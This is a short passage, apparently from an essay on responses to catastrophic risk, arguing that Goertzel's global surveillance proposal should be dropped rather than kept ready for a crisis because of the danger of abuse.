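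Some ideas should still be dropped rather than kept ready for a crisis, including Goertzel's global surveillance system. Most democracies would probably reject it even after a disaster, and any that did build it would do so in a panic, when the danger of abuse would be greatest.
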